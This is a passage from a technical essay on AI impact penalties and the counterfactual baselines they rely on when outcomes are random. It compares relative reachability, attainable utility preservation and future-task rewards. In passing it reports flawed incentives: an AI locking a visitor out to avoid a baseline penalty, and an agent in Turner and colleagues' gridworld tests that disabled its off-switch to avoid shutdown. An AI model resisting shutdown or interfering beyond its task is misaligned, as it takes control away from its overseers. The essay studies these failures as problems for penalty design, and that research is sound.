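Kocurek, in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, thinks the argument proves less than this. It assumes that "it would have survived" conflicts with "it could have broken", and that any chance of breaking is enough to make "it could have broken" true. Kocurek proves that these two principles, together with some modest further assumptions, lead to absurd results, such as that a flipped coin could not have both some chance of landing heads and some chance of landing tails. He proposes to separate truth from *settled* truth, which requires a chance of 1. "Tomorrow's coin toss will land heads" isn't false just because nothing yet settles how the coin will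 land, and he thinks the same goes for claims about how an untossed coin would have landed.

Kocurek acknowledges that tomorrow's toss will eventually happen and settle the matter, while the untossed coin will never be tossed. He doubts that this difference makes counterfactuals false, but it is decisive for an impact penalty, because even if he is right, the designer would never observe the baseline.

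Some philosophers think there is a definite fact about what would have happened even if chance is real. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes primitive modal facts, which are facts about what would have happened that don't reduce to any other facts. According to *Contra counterfactism* (2020), such views can imply that even if nobody tosses a coin 1,000 times, there is an exact number of times it would have landed heads. These facts would determine a single baseline state, but Stefánsson calls them unobservable, so the designer would have no way of finding out what that state is.

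### Morgenbesser's coin

An example named after the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser suggests how there could be a fact about what would have happened even if chance is real. A friend tosses an indeterministic coin and offers you a bet on heads. You decline, and the coin lands heads. Most people agree that you would have won if you had taken the bet. Your decision had no causal influence on the toss, so when they imagine you betting, they keep the result the same.

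Suppose that someone else had tossed the coin instead of your friend. The chance of heads would have been the same, but few people feel sure that this toss would have landed heads too. Holding the actual outcome fixed requires that it be causally independent of the change, not just equally likely. In the vase room, the equal-risk policy leaves the odds at 10%, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether to hold the actual outcome fixed.

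Suppose the visitor opens the door at noon whatever the AI does, and the quantum draw sets off the motor. The AI was sorting boxes across the room and had no influence on the draw. If we hold the draw fixed, the vase also breaks in the inaction world, so the baseline is a single state, broken, as in the matched model. But suppose instead that the AI opened the door a minute before noon. Without the AI, a different draw would have taken place at noon. That draw never happened, so there is no actual result to carry over, and the baseline is again a 10% chance of breaking.

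This kind of baseline also changes with time. While a coin is in the air, nobody can justifiably say "if I bet, I will win", but once it has landed, they can say "I would have won". Similarly, an AI choosing its action before the door opens has only a distribution over baseline states, but someone computing its penalty afterwards may have a definite state.

We then need to know which chance events the AI influenced. A robot that moves around a room makes noise, stirs the air and gets in people's way, so fewer events stay independent of it as time goes on. This should be a bigger problem for the inaction baseline than for the stepwise baseline, where the actual and counterfactual worlds have had only one step to diverge.

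### Dawid's objection and stochastic potential outcomes

Statisticians have a similar dispute about *potential outcomes*. The vase's potential outcomes are its condition if the AI works and its condition if the AI is idle. The standard approach assumes that both exist in every run, before anyone decides whether to switch the AI on. Philip Dawid has argued since 2000 that causal inference doesn't need these pairs of outcomes.

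Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, repeat the objection in a dispute about medical treatment. They say the pairs make sense only in a deterministic universe. Even there, they find it hard to accommodate an outside agent who freely decides whether to treat, or conditions that arise after treatment. They add that people would have to rely on probabilities anyway, because nobody has the information needed for perfect prediction. This last point is about whether the pairs are useful, so someone could accept it and still believe that they exist.

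Dawid and Senn call the free number in the joint table *ξ*. If *τ* is the difference between the two breakage rates, the probability that the vase breaks only with the AI at work is (*ξ* + *τ*)/2, and the probability that it breaks only with the AI idle is (*ξ* − *τ*)/2. Their sum, *ξ*, is the probability that the AI makes any difference to the vase, and also the AI's average penalty (0 in the matched model, 0.20 in the swapped one). Someone who believes in potential outcomes will say that *ξ* has a true value we can't discover. Dawid and Senn doubt that, in typical cases, *ξ* is the probability of anything real.

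They make an exception for deterministic systems that we understand completely, where both outcomes are predictable. In other cases, the designer can use their approach to predict the 10% rate under inaction for rooms of this kind, but can't conclude anything from it about the particular vase that broke.

*Stochastic potential outcomes* are a compromise in which each possible action has a probability of each outcome in a particular case, but only the action someone takes has a definite outcome. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) traces the idea to a reply that Robins and Greenland published alongside Dawid's original paper in 2000. They treated the outcomes under different actions as independent once the model includes all the relevant causes, as Dawid had suggested. Beckers also cites a recent example by Gelman and Mikhaeil, in which someone must play Russian roulette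 with either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber revolver. Suppose the player picks the six-chamber gun and dies. If the outcomes are independent, this death doesn't change the probabilities for the other gun, so the player would have had a 6/7 chance of surviving with it.

### Causal models without hidden noise

Sander Beckers, a researcher at University College London, has developed this compromise into a general theory of counterfactuals. In Pearl's theory, the actual outcome is evidence about hidden noise, and therefore about what would have happened otherwise. Beckers drops the assumption that this noise exists. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2024) introduces models that contain a causal diagram and, for each variable, the probabilities of its values given its direct causes.

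To answer a counterfactual question, Beckers first sets the probability of the actual outcome to 1 given the combination of direct causes that occurred. He leaves the probabilities for every other combination unchanged, then imposes the alternative action and works out the consequences.

Suppose the vase breaks under the equal-risk policy, and the model contains only the AI's action and the vase, with an arrow from the action to the vase. In Beckers's theory, inaction keeps its original probability because it didn't occur, so the vase would have had a 10% chance of breaking. This is the same figure as in the independent coupling, because what happened to the vase has no bearing on what would have happened under inaction. Pearl's theory allows any figure from 0% to 100%, depending on the unknown noise.

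A variable keeps its actual value if none of its direct causes change, which builds in the intuition about Morgenbesser's coin. It also makes the answer depend heavily on the diagram. Take the room where clumsy visitors come on 20% of days and the vase breaks on half of those days, with or without the AI. If the vase breaks while the AI is following the equal-risk policy, Beckers's rule gives these answers:

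| Causes of the vase's condition in the model | Chance that it would also have broken under inaction |
|---|---|
| The AI's action | 10% |
| The AI's action and the visitor's clumsiness | 50% |
| The visitor's clumsiness only | 100% |

All three diagrams give the same breakage rates. Beckers guards against leaving out the visitor by applying his theory only to *causally complete* models, which include enough of the causes to screen off all the others. But completeness doesn't determine whether there should be an arrow from the AI's action to the vase. He allows arrows that make no difference to the probabilities, so we can't choose between the last two rows by comparing inaction with the equal-risk policy. The higher-risk policy raises the breakage rate, so if the designer lists it as a third value of the same action variable, the model must include the arrow. Adding an option that the AI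 never took can thus lower the answer from 100% to 50%.

Beckers's rule does give an idle AI a penalty of zero, because supposing that it had been idle changes nothing. The same AI gets an average penalty of 0.18 when the designer simulates inaction with fresh luck. Under Beckers's rule, an AI that follows the equal-risk policy gets that average penalty instead, at least under the diagram in the first row.

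Fausto Barbero's rival logic doesn't protect the idle AI in this way. If Alice flips a coin and it lands heads, Barbero's logic doesn't guarantee that it would have landed heads had she flipped it. Beckers objects that this is a prediction about Alice's next flip. According to *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023), they disagree about what a counterfactual supposes: in Barbero's approach, someone steps in to force the action, while Beckers's approach is closer to Lewis's comparison of similar worlds. Beckers's reading better fits a penalty meant to measure what the AI changed.

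The theory gives an especially simple result for language models, which generate text by drawing one token, or piece of text, at a time. Beckers (2025) shows in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that running a model again on a different prompt is enough to find out what it might have answered to that prompt. Every token depends on the prompt, so none of the original draws carry over.

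In a Markov decision process, some actual chance outcomes can carry over to the inaction baseline. This happens when both paths reach the same state at the same step and the AI takes the same action there. Suppose the AI dusts a shelf, then waits while a visitor breaks a vase. If dusting leaves the room in the same state as idleness would have, the vase also breaks in the baseline. If the state includes how clean the shelf is, the two paths differ, and the theory requires a new random draw of the visitor's behaviour. An irrelevant detail can thus change the vase's breaking in the baseline from a certainty to a 10% chance. Beckers leaves what to hold fixed in decision processes to future work.

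### If the noise is only a device

Defenders of structural causal models can reply that the noise is only a convenient way to write down probabilities, and that nobody has to believe it exists to use it.

This is a good defence of the notation, but if we accept it, we can no longer claim that the model shows what would have happened to this vase. If *U* doesn't represent anything in the room, then no fact about the room makes either the matched model or the swapped model right, and the choice between their penalties is a matter of convention.

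Beckers makes the same point against Pearl's *response variables*. The response variable for the vase would have four values: the vase breaks whether the AI works or is idle, survives in both cases, breaks only if the AI works, or breaks only if the AI is idle. Pearl often describes these variables as standing for real but unobserved details, such as a patient's physiology and history. Beckers argues that details of this kind don't always exist. Suppose a physical quantity has three possible states, 1, 2 and 3, with no finer detail, and it determines an outcome with three values. A scientist records only whether the state is 1. When it isn't, the outcome is still uncertain, so Pearl's method adds a hidden variable to determine it. For that variable to be a separate property of the world, it must also be able to take different values when the state is 1. But this would divide state 1 into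 several states, and by assumption it has no finer detail.

The world in this example is deterministic, so the uncertainty comes from the scientist's coarse description. "The state had not been 1" could mean that it was 2 or 3. "The AI had done nothing" is coarse in the same way, since the AI could have stood by the shelf or been switched off in a cupboard. The visitor might have taken a different route in each case. So the fact about the baseline can be missing even without objective chance. Here the designer can supply it by specifying exactly what inaction involves, but that wouldn't help with the quantum draw.

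Beckers's own theory has a version with noise, in which a separate, independent random variable determines the outcome of each action. He admits that the independence is artificial but argues that every other coupling adds an unfounded connection between what happened and what didn't. That is convincing for a program whose random draws we can list in full. But if a loose shoelace would have tripped a visitor with or without the AI, the two outcomes really are connected, and a model that leaves out the shoelace and assumes independence gets the baseline wrong.

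## Which impact measures need to know what would have happened?

An impact measure can average over chance before or after comparing the AI's world with the baseline world, and this order affects whether it depends on the coupling between actual and baseline outcomes. If the designer averages within each world first, the separate distributions of outcomes are enough. If the designer compares one actual state with one baseline state and then averages the penalties, the result usually depends on the coupling, which experiments don't reveal.

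### Averaging before or after comparing

Let *g* be a number that describes a state, here 1 if the vase is broken and 0 if it is intact. Let *S* be the actual state at the end of a run, *S*′ the baseline state, and E an average over chance. The two orders give two different penalties:

Average first: |E[*g*(*S*)] − E[*g*(*S*′)]|

Compare first: E[|*g*(*S*) − *g*(*S*′)|]

The first formula contains two averages, and an experimenter can estimate each from its own set of runs. The second contains one average over pairs of states, so computing it requires their joint distribution.

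In the vase room, the compare-first penalty is the probability that the vase's state differs between the actual and baseline worlds. This equals the sum of the two breakage rates minus twice the probability that the vase breaks in both worlds. Under the higher-risk policy, the vase breaks in both worlds with probability 0.10 if the same noise drives both, 0.03 if the draws are independent, and 0 if the breaks never coincide. With independent draws, the penalty is 0.30 + 0.10 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.34.

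| Policy | Compare first, same noise | Compare first, independent draws | Compare first, most opposed | Average first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-risk | 0 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Higher-risk | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The average-first penalty is the difference in expected breakage, and it does not depend on the coupling. It is also a lower bound on the compare-first penalty, because breaks that the AI causes and breaks that it prevents cancel out when outcomes are averaged first, but not when they are compared pair by pair. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) covers averages over pairs of outcomes more generally. The separate distributions of the two outcomes determine such an average if the outcomes always rise and fall together, and otherwise only give bounds on it.

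Within each column of the table, the higher-risk policy has the larger penalty, but the coupling can change the order of the penalties as well as their size, because different policies can be coupled with inaction in different ways. For example, the swapped model could include a third policy, under which the vase breaks whenever it would have broken under inaction and on another 15% of occasions. This policy breaks two and a half times as many vases as the equal-risk policy, but its compare-first penalty is only 0.15, while the equal-risk policy's is 0.20. In the matched model, the equal-risk policy's penalty would be 0 and the order would reverse, although the breakage rates are the same.

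Designers who don't deliberately choose a coupling still end up with one. If they simulate inaction with fresh random noise each time, they get the independent coupling, and even an AI that does nothing has an average penalty of 0.18. This can change how policies rank, because the added penalty differs between them. Suppose the AI can lock the door so that no visitor comes in and the vase never breaks. The baseline vase still breaks 10% of the time, so locking the door has an average penalty of 0.10, less than doing nothing. The AI therefore has a reason to interfere with visitors even if it has no task. If both worlds use the same noise, doing nothing has a penalty of 0 and locking the door has an average penalty of 0.10, so the two policies rank as the designer wanted.

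### Penalties that split into two parts

The coupling matters unless the deviation measure is the sum of a part that depends only on the actual state and a part that depends only on the baseline state. For such a measure, the average penalty is the sum of two separate averages, however nonlinear each part is. For example, a repair bill might grow with the square of the damage, but the average of the actual bill minus the baseline bill still depends only on the two separate distributions. The common claim that the coupling matters when the measure is nonlinear is therefore close but not exact.

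With a single vase, four numbers are enough to check the condition. Write *d*(broken, intact) for the penalty when the actual vase is broken and the baseline vase is intact, and so on. Then compute

*d*(broken, broken) + *d*(intact, intact) − *d*(broken, intact) − *d*(intact, broken)

If the probability of a break in both worlds rises while the two breakage rates stay fixed, the average penalty changes by a multiple of that rise, and the multiple depends on the penalty. For a penalty of 1 whenever the vases differ, the multiple is −2. Moving from the most opposed coupling to the same-noise coupling raises the probability of a double break by 0.10, so it lowers the average penalty by 0.20, as in the table. The multiple is −1 for a penalty of 1 only when the AI's vase is broken and the baseline vase is intact. It is 0 for a signed difference, which is 1 when only the AI's vase breaks and −1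 when only the baseline vase does.

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, proved a general version of this rule. In their setting, someone chooses between treatments, and the loss may depend on what would have happened under every treatment. Given data as good as those from a randomised experiment, the difference in average loss between any two decision rules is identified if and only if the loss is *additive*, meaning it is a sum of terms that each involve the outcome of one treatment. The loss may also include a term that mixes the outcomes but does not depend on the choice, because that term cancels when we compare two rules.

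A penalty can therefore refer to what would have happened and still not need a coupling. In one of Koch and Imai's examples, a judge can release an arrested person, release them under supervision, or detain them until trial. One possible loss applies when the judge detains someone who would have committed no crime if released. This involves only one unseen outcome, and its average depends on how many people commit no crime when released. Another possible loss applies when the judge releases someone who then commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. This involves two outcomes for the same person, so its average isn't identified.

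With an additive penalty, the inaction baseline has no effect on the AI's decisions. The AI can't affect what would have happened if it had never acted, so the baseline part of the penalty has the same average under every policy. For the signed difference, this leaves an ordinary penalty for broken vases, which the AI can reduce by locking the visitor out. Koch and Imai prove a related result for choices between two options, where every additive loss ranks decision rules in the same way as some loss that ignores the unchosen option.

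A baseline that discourages interference therefore needs a comparison that can't be split into separate terms for the actual and counterfactual outcomes, such as the absolute value of their difference. The designer still has to decide whether to apply the comparison before or after averaging over random outcomes, and the main impact measures differ on this.

### Relative reachability compares states

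*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how many options the AI has lost compared with the baseline:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*n*) Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all *n* states *x*. The reachability *R*(*s*; *x*) measures, from 0 to 1, how well the AI could get from *s* to *x* if it tried. In the undiscounted version, it is the highest probability of ever reaching *x*, while the discounted version also falls as the number of steps increases. Because of the maximum, the measure counts only losses, so states that become easier to reach can't offset those that become harder to reach.

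Suppose the AI in the vase room could still break an intact vase at the end of the run but could not mend a broken one. If the actual vase is broken and the baseline vase is intact, the AI has lost access to one of the two states, intact and broken, so the undiscounted penalty is 1/2. If the actual vase is intact and the baseline vase is broken, the AI has lost nothing, so the penalty is 0. The average penalty is therefore half the probability that the vase breaks only in the actual world. For the equal-risk policy, this is 0 under the same-noise coupling, 0.045 under the independent coupling and 0.05 under the most opposed coupling. For the higher-risk policy, the corresponding values are 0.10, 0.135 and 0.15.

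*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), a paper on measuring the harm of treatments, deals with probabilities of the same form, the chance that one outcome is worse than another in the same case. These probabilities also depend on the coupling.

The formula accounts for chance events that come after a given state, because reachability is an average over everything that might happen from that state onward. The coupling is needed only for the chance events that produced the two states.

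Delayed effects make later luck a problem again. If the AI puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step and breaks only when it falls off the end. To catch this, Krakovna and colleagues use *inaction rollouts*, which continue from both the current state and the baseline state with the AI idle, and compare what the AI could reach along the way. They compute the rollouts recursively with a function that maps each state to the single state that follows if the AI does nothing. Such a function exists only in a deterministic world. In a random world, a designer could average over the possible next states instead. The two starting states would still need to be coupled, but the later steps would not, because the formula applies the maximum only after adding up each rollout.

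The paper acknowledges that the method for learning reachability also assumes determinism. Each time the AI moves from one state to another, it records that move as an available route and updates every longer route that could use it. In a random world, it would record a transition that happens only one time in ten as a dependable route.

### Attainable utility preservation compares averages

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the reachability of states with the AI's ability to pursue a set of other goals. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the penalty for action *a* in state *s* is

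Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, no-op)|

where "no-op" is the action of doing nothing. The *Q-value* *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward of type *i* that the AI could expect if it took action *a* now and then pursued that reward as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. It is already an average over chance, so the comparison comes second. As Naiff and Goel note in their review, this means that the baseline list of Q-values isn't random, unlike a baseline state.

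We can apply the formula to the vase room by treating each policy as a single action and using one auxiliary reward, which is 1 if the vase is intact at the end. The Q-value is 0.90 for doing nothing, 0.90 for the equal-risk policy and 0.70 for the higher-risk policy. The penalty is therefore 0 for the equal-risk policy and 0.20 for the higher-risk policy under every coupling. An idle AI has no penalty, because the formula subtracts the Q-value of doing nothing from itself.

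However, the name of a measure doesn't settle whether it needs to know what would have happened. Krakovna and colleagues added attainable utility to a 2019 revision of their paper as a comparison of states, |*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)|, where *V* is the best expected reward from a state. In a deterministic world, the two versions of attainable utility agree apart from a discount factor. In the vase room, *V* is 1 for an intact vase and 0 for a broken one, so the second version gives the probability that the two vases differ. For the equal-risk policy, that is anywhere from 0 to 0.20, depending on the coupling. Measures based on a list of features, such as air pressure in a city or a share price, can also go either way. Naiff and Goel define these with an unspecified divergence between the actual and baseline features, which could be a comparison of two distributions. But their example is the expected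 size of the largest difference, which depends on the coupling.

Relative reachability uses one specific counterfactual trajectory as its baseline. The Q-value form of attainable utility preservation uses an average over all the trajectories that might follow from doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues' 2021 claim that existing impact penalties use one specific counterfactual trajectory is therefore too broad.

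Averaging first can leave harm unpenalized. In the swapped model, the AI blocks the visitor on some days and knocks over the vase with its elbow on others. The equal-risk policy still has a penalty of 0, because the breaks it causes and the breaks it prevents cancel out in the average.

How much cancels depends on what the AI can see before it acts, because the measure averages only over luck that the AI hasn't yet seen. Suppose that all of *U*, including the visitor's clumsiness, is part of the state when the AI chooses its move. On the 10% of days when the vase would have broken anyway, blocking the visitor raises the Q-value from 0 to 1. On the 10% of days when the AI's elbow breaks the vase, the Q-value falls from 1 to 0. The penalty is 1 on each of those days, so it averages 0.20, while in the matched model it stays at 0. These are the same-occasion penalties that the missing coupling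 would have given. Ordinary experiments are enough to find them here because the luck is visible in advance, so the experiments can show what each action does in each case.

Delayed effects cause difficulties for this measure too. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an AI will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on, so with their default discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. But the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is only 1, because the Q-value of doing nothing is calculated as if the AI would pursue the auxiliary reward from the next step onward, which means disabling the switch then. The remedy is to leave the AI idle for several steps after each of the two actions and compare the Q-values at the end. Each of these rollouts has one end state in a deterministic gridworld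 but many possible end states in a random world, so the designer again has to choose whether to average before or after comparing.

### The future-task reward draws the baseline separately

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues rewards the AI for keeping future tasks possible. Each future task is to reach some goal state. To stop the AI from protecting options that would have disappeared anyway, the method adds a *reference agent*, a hypothetical copy that starts the future task from the baseline state. The AI gets credit for a task only once both of them have reached the goal. If the AI needs *N* steps and the reference agent needs *N*′, the value of the task is

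E[*γ*^max(*N*, *N*′)]

where *γ* is a discount factor just below 1. The slower of the two sets the value.

The no-interference theorem follows from this formula. Whatever the AI does, the larger of *N* and *N*′ is at least *N*′, so the value is at most *γ*^*N*′. In a deterministic world, an AI that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so *N* equals *N*′ and the AI reaches this maximum on every task. No other policy can earn more auxiliary reward, so this reward gives the AI no reason to interfere. In this setting, the reward also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

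The theorem covers only deterministic worlds, and the second half of its proof fails in stochastic ones. The paper's algorithm draws the next states of the AI and the reference agent separately, and its formula for the value multiplies their probabilities. An AI that follows the baseline policy can therefore end up in a different state from its reference agent by chance.

Take a future task that needs an intact vase, such as arranging flowers in it, and ignore the discount. If the AI does nothing, its vase is intact with probability 0.90, and so is the reference agent's. With separate draws, both are intact with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. If the AI locks the visitor out, its own vase is certain to survive, so the probability that both are intact rises to 0.90. The reward therefore creates an incentive to interfere, although it is meant to remove that incentive.

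If both worlds use the same random seed, the two vases always match when the AI does nothing, so both are intact with probability 0.90. The AI then gains nothing by locking the door. The theorem holds for each seed and therefore for the average over seeds, which is why the paper's appendix on chance requires the baseline policy to be optimal given the seed.

This algorithm always gives a definite number in a random world because it assumes the coupling is independent, whereas relative reachability requires the designer to specify a coupling.

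### What the experiments tested

Most of the early experiments couldn't have exposed these problems because their environments had no randomness. In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability and attainable utility on gridworlds, small maps of squares that the AI moves around. With the stepwise inaction baseline, both measures avoided interfering with the sushi, putting the vase back on the belt, and pushing a box into a corner where it couldn't be recovered. They used a perfect model of the environment to work out what would follow from doing nothing, and left learning the baseline from experience to future work. They reported no stepwise baseline results for a further test with an off-switch, because their recursive rollouts assumed determinism and that assumption didn't hold.

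Turner and colleagues also used gridworlds in 2019, and most of their AIs planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. One version learned its Q-values by trial and error instead. It avoided trapping a crate with as few as five random auxiliary rewards, but it disabled the off-switch because of the delayed-effect problem.

The 2020 tests of the future-task reward were similar. In the sushi restaurant, an AI without a reference agent interfered once per episode, and adding the reference agent reduced this to zero. When a neural network approximated the reward, adding the reference agent reduced the rate from 0.64 to 0.05. The dish reaches the person in every run unless the AI takes it, so the idle AI and its reference agent always observe the same outcome. The tests support the theorem in the setting it covers but don't cover the incentive to lock the door.

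*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) introduced chance into tests of attainable utility preservation. It used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die according to fixed rules while the AI moves among them. The AI earns reward for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked areas, and the side effect to avoid is disturbing green cells. One of the four tasks, append-spawn, also has spawners that create yellow cells at random.

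The AI first explored at random, and a small neural network learned to compress the AI's observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. A second network then learned the Q-values for that reward, and the penalty compared the Q-value of the chosen action with the Q-value of doing nothing. Computing the penalty didn't require generating a baseline state, so it required neither a simulator nor a coupling.

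On the append-spawn task, which has random spawners, the AI with attainable utility preservation earned 111% of the reward of a standard learner with no penalty and caused 39% as many side effects. A simpler penalty for differences from the starting state usually left the AI wandering without earning any reward. Attainable utility preservation had more mixed results on the three tasks without random spawners. It removed only about a quarter of the side effects on one task, and on another it cut them to 63% of the level without a penalty but also earned less reward.

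SafeLife shows that an average-first penalty can work in a large random environment. But it included only one random task, and its side-effect score compared the final patterns of green cells with those that would have developed without the AI. The score didn't measure whether the AI caused losses on some occasions and prevented them on others, which is when the two orders of averaging give different results.

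### Later work

Later penalties have mostly kept the average-first form. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* has several overseers score both the AI's proposed action and a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a human, and adds up the differences. An overseer can be a smaller language model or a simple rule. Each gives one number per action before anyone knows the outcome, so there are no pairs of outcomes to couple. The scores need not be expected values, though, so the penalty measures impact only as well as the overseers do. The paper's guarantee is about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which is observable, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the AI meets.

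*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* averages the negative changes across several Q-functions and ignores the positive ones. Ignoring gains doesn't by itself make a coupling necessary. If the Q-values are for actions, they are already averaged over random outcomes before the formula discards the gains. If they are for the particular states that followed, the penalty has the same problem as relative reachability.

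A baseline can also be a single expected value. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a proposal by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy for AIs that can hand any decision to a human. The baseline is the expected performance of an AI that always hands over the decision. Estimating it requires runs in which the human decides, but nobody has to know how the human would have done when the AI decided for itself.

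According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the problem has so far come up less often for AI agents built on language models, because researchers have mostly studied side effects in evaluations. One such test, ToolEmu, replaces an agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that risky actions do no damage. A developer could turn a test like this into an impact penalty by running the imitation once with the agent's action and once without it, then comparing the two final states. But the language model would sample new responses in each run, so even an idle agent would get a penalty. Averaging many runs of each kind before comparing them would avoid this.

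## Does comparing probabilities instead of outcomes avoid the problem?

A designer can compute a penalty that compares averages, like attainable utility preservation, without knowing what would have happened on a particular occasion. The designer can also compare whole probability distributions and penalise the AI only for changing the odds. This removes the need for a coupling, because experiments can reveal the odds with and without the AI. Researchers proposed this approach mainly because they were worried about chaos, though, not because of missing data.

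### Why chaos defeats a state-by-state comparison

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow until they affect almost everything about it. The weather is the standard example.

Suppose a chaotic process determines whether the vase breaks. It starts with a random number between 0 and 1. At each step the number doubles and loses any whole part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. If the number is below 0.10 after twelve steps, the vase breaks. Now suppose the AI adds 0.0001 to the starting number by moving across the room. This gap also doubles at each step, reaching about 0.41 after twelve. The vase still breaks in 10% of runs, with or without the AI's movement. But two numbers that far apart can't both be below 0.10, so the vase never breaks both with and without the movement in the same run. The movement therefore changes the outcome in 20% of runs.

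Using the same random seed in both worlds doesn't help, because both already start from the same random number. If the penalty is 1 whenever the vase's state differs between the actual and baseline worlds, the nudge has an average penalty of 0.20. In the matched model, the higher-risk policy triples the breakage rate and has the same average penalty.

Lindner and colleagues argue that this leaves the designer without a good penalty weight. If the weight is high, the AI does nothing, because ordinary movement is penalized as much as serious damage. A weight low enough to let the AI move may also be too low to deter real side effects, which the penalty doesn't distinguish from chaotic changes. The problem is less serious when only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have chaotic consequences, because the AI can do most tasks without them.

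In the real world, almost every action has such consequences. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which slightly alters the weather and so delays a conception somewhere by a few seconds. A different person is born, and history goes differently. They conclude that an impact measure should count only effects that someone could have predicted.

Chaos also makes the baseline state very hard to compute. In *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on simulated systems whose equations they knew. One was the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of air convection, which they ran with random disturbances and measurement errors. They then followed the usual procedure of estimating the hidden states and disturbances from the noisy record (abduction), moving one coordinate of the starting point by 0.0001 (action), and rerunning the equations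 with the estimated disturbances (prediction).

With the true parameters, the reconstructed path stayed close to a reference path for about 500 time steps. It diverged after about 300 steps with estimated parameters, and after about 10 with parameters sampled from the range the data left plausible. The same method had reproduced the actual run accurately. A second chaotic model, the Rössler system, gave similar results. In a non-chaotic model of population growth, the reconstructions stayed reasonably close to the reference even when the researchers doubled the starting population from 10 to 20.

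The reference path left out the random disturbances, so part of the gap comes from them and would exist even if the researchers had estimated them perfectly. Still, a model can fit the observed outcomes very well and be useless for estimating counterfactual ones. More precise measurement helps only a little. In the doubling example, measuring the starting number ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only three or four steps.

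### The same odds with different outcomes

Brett Park explains in *Causation Beyond Manipulation* why chaos is much less of a problem when we compare probabilities. In the familiar story, a butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil and a tornado strikes Texas weeks later. If the butterfly hadn't flapped, the tornado very probably wouldn't have happened. Yet the probability of a tornado at that place and time is practically the same whether or not the butterfly flaps.

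These claims are compatible because any change in the distant past effectively randomizes the later weather. A tornado at a particular place and time is rare, so without the flap, the tornado would almost certainly not have happened. But the flap also randomizes the weather, and a tornado is no more likely with it than without it.

The mathematical property behind this is *mixing*. If *A* is an event now and *B* is an event at a later time *t*, then as *t* increases,

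P(*B* at time *t* | *A* now) → P(*B*)

Park compares this to a drop of ink in a glass of water, which eventually spreads evenly through the glass wherever it lands. The doubling example behaves the same way. Suppose the AI's movement puts the starting number between 0.2 and 0.3, while inaction puts it between 0.3 and 0.4. After two steps, the number is below 0.10 in 25% of runs with movement and in none without it. After ten steps, the figures are 10.06% with movement and 9.96% without it.

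A penalty on changes in probability therefore applies to the AI's effects while they are predictable and fades once chaos makes them unpredictable. This is close to what people usually mean by a side effect. We would blame a robot for knocking over a vase, but not for a storm that its movements happened to set off a month later.

The equality holds only for events described in broad terms, such as "the butterfly flapped". In the deterministic systems Park discusses, an exact description of the flap and everything else would determine whether the tornado occurs. We can't use this to steer the weather, because that would take what Park calls godlike powers of control and prediction. But the argument is weaker for an AI that can predict much more than we can.

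### Armstrong and Levinstein's noisy switch

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing probabilities before most of the state-by-state penalties existed. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins by that vote. The breakfast changed who governs the country, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't think it should count as high impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close election. They care about which changes someone could have predicted beforehand from knowing that the AI was on.

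To define the comparison, they use the start signal that an unstable gas occasionally blocks. Let *X* be the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and *not X* the rare event that it doesn't. Let *V* be a long list of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference in the probability of any combination of values *v*:

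*R* = max over *v* of |P(*V* = *v* | *X*) − P(*V* = *v* | not *X*)|

If *V* records only whether the vase is broken, *R* is 0 for the equal-risk policy and 0.20 for the higher-risk policy.

The list has to be *coarse-grained*, meaning that it groups together worlds that differ only in unimportant details. An exact description of the world would include whether the AI is running, so every world would have probability zero either given *X* or given not *X*, and the comparison would be useless. For the same reason, the designer has to leave out variables that depend too directly on whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity consumption. The whole county's consumption is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

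### What the random switch achieves

Conditional probabilities can mislead when people decide whether to run the AI, as in the earlier example of staff who left it idle on safer days. A truly random switch is unrelated to the visitor's clumsiness or anything else in the room, so the days when the gas blocks the signal are a fair sample of all days. The probability of a broken vase given *not X* therefore equals its probability when an experimenter keeps the AI off.

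Each activation is therefore a small randomised experiment, and anyone who repeats it often enough can estimate both distributions without assuming anything about couplings. Armstrong and Levinstein use conditional probabilities for simplicity, but mention in a footnote that a designer might prefer a causal or counterfactual supposition. When the switch is random, conditioning on *not X* gives the same distribution as imposing it.

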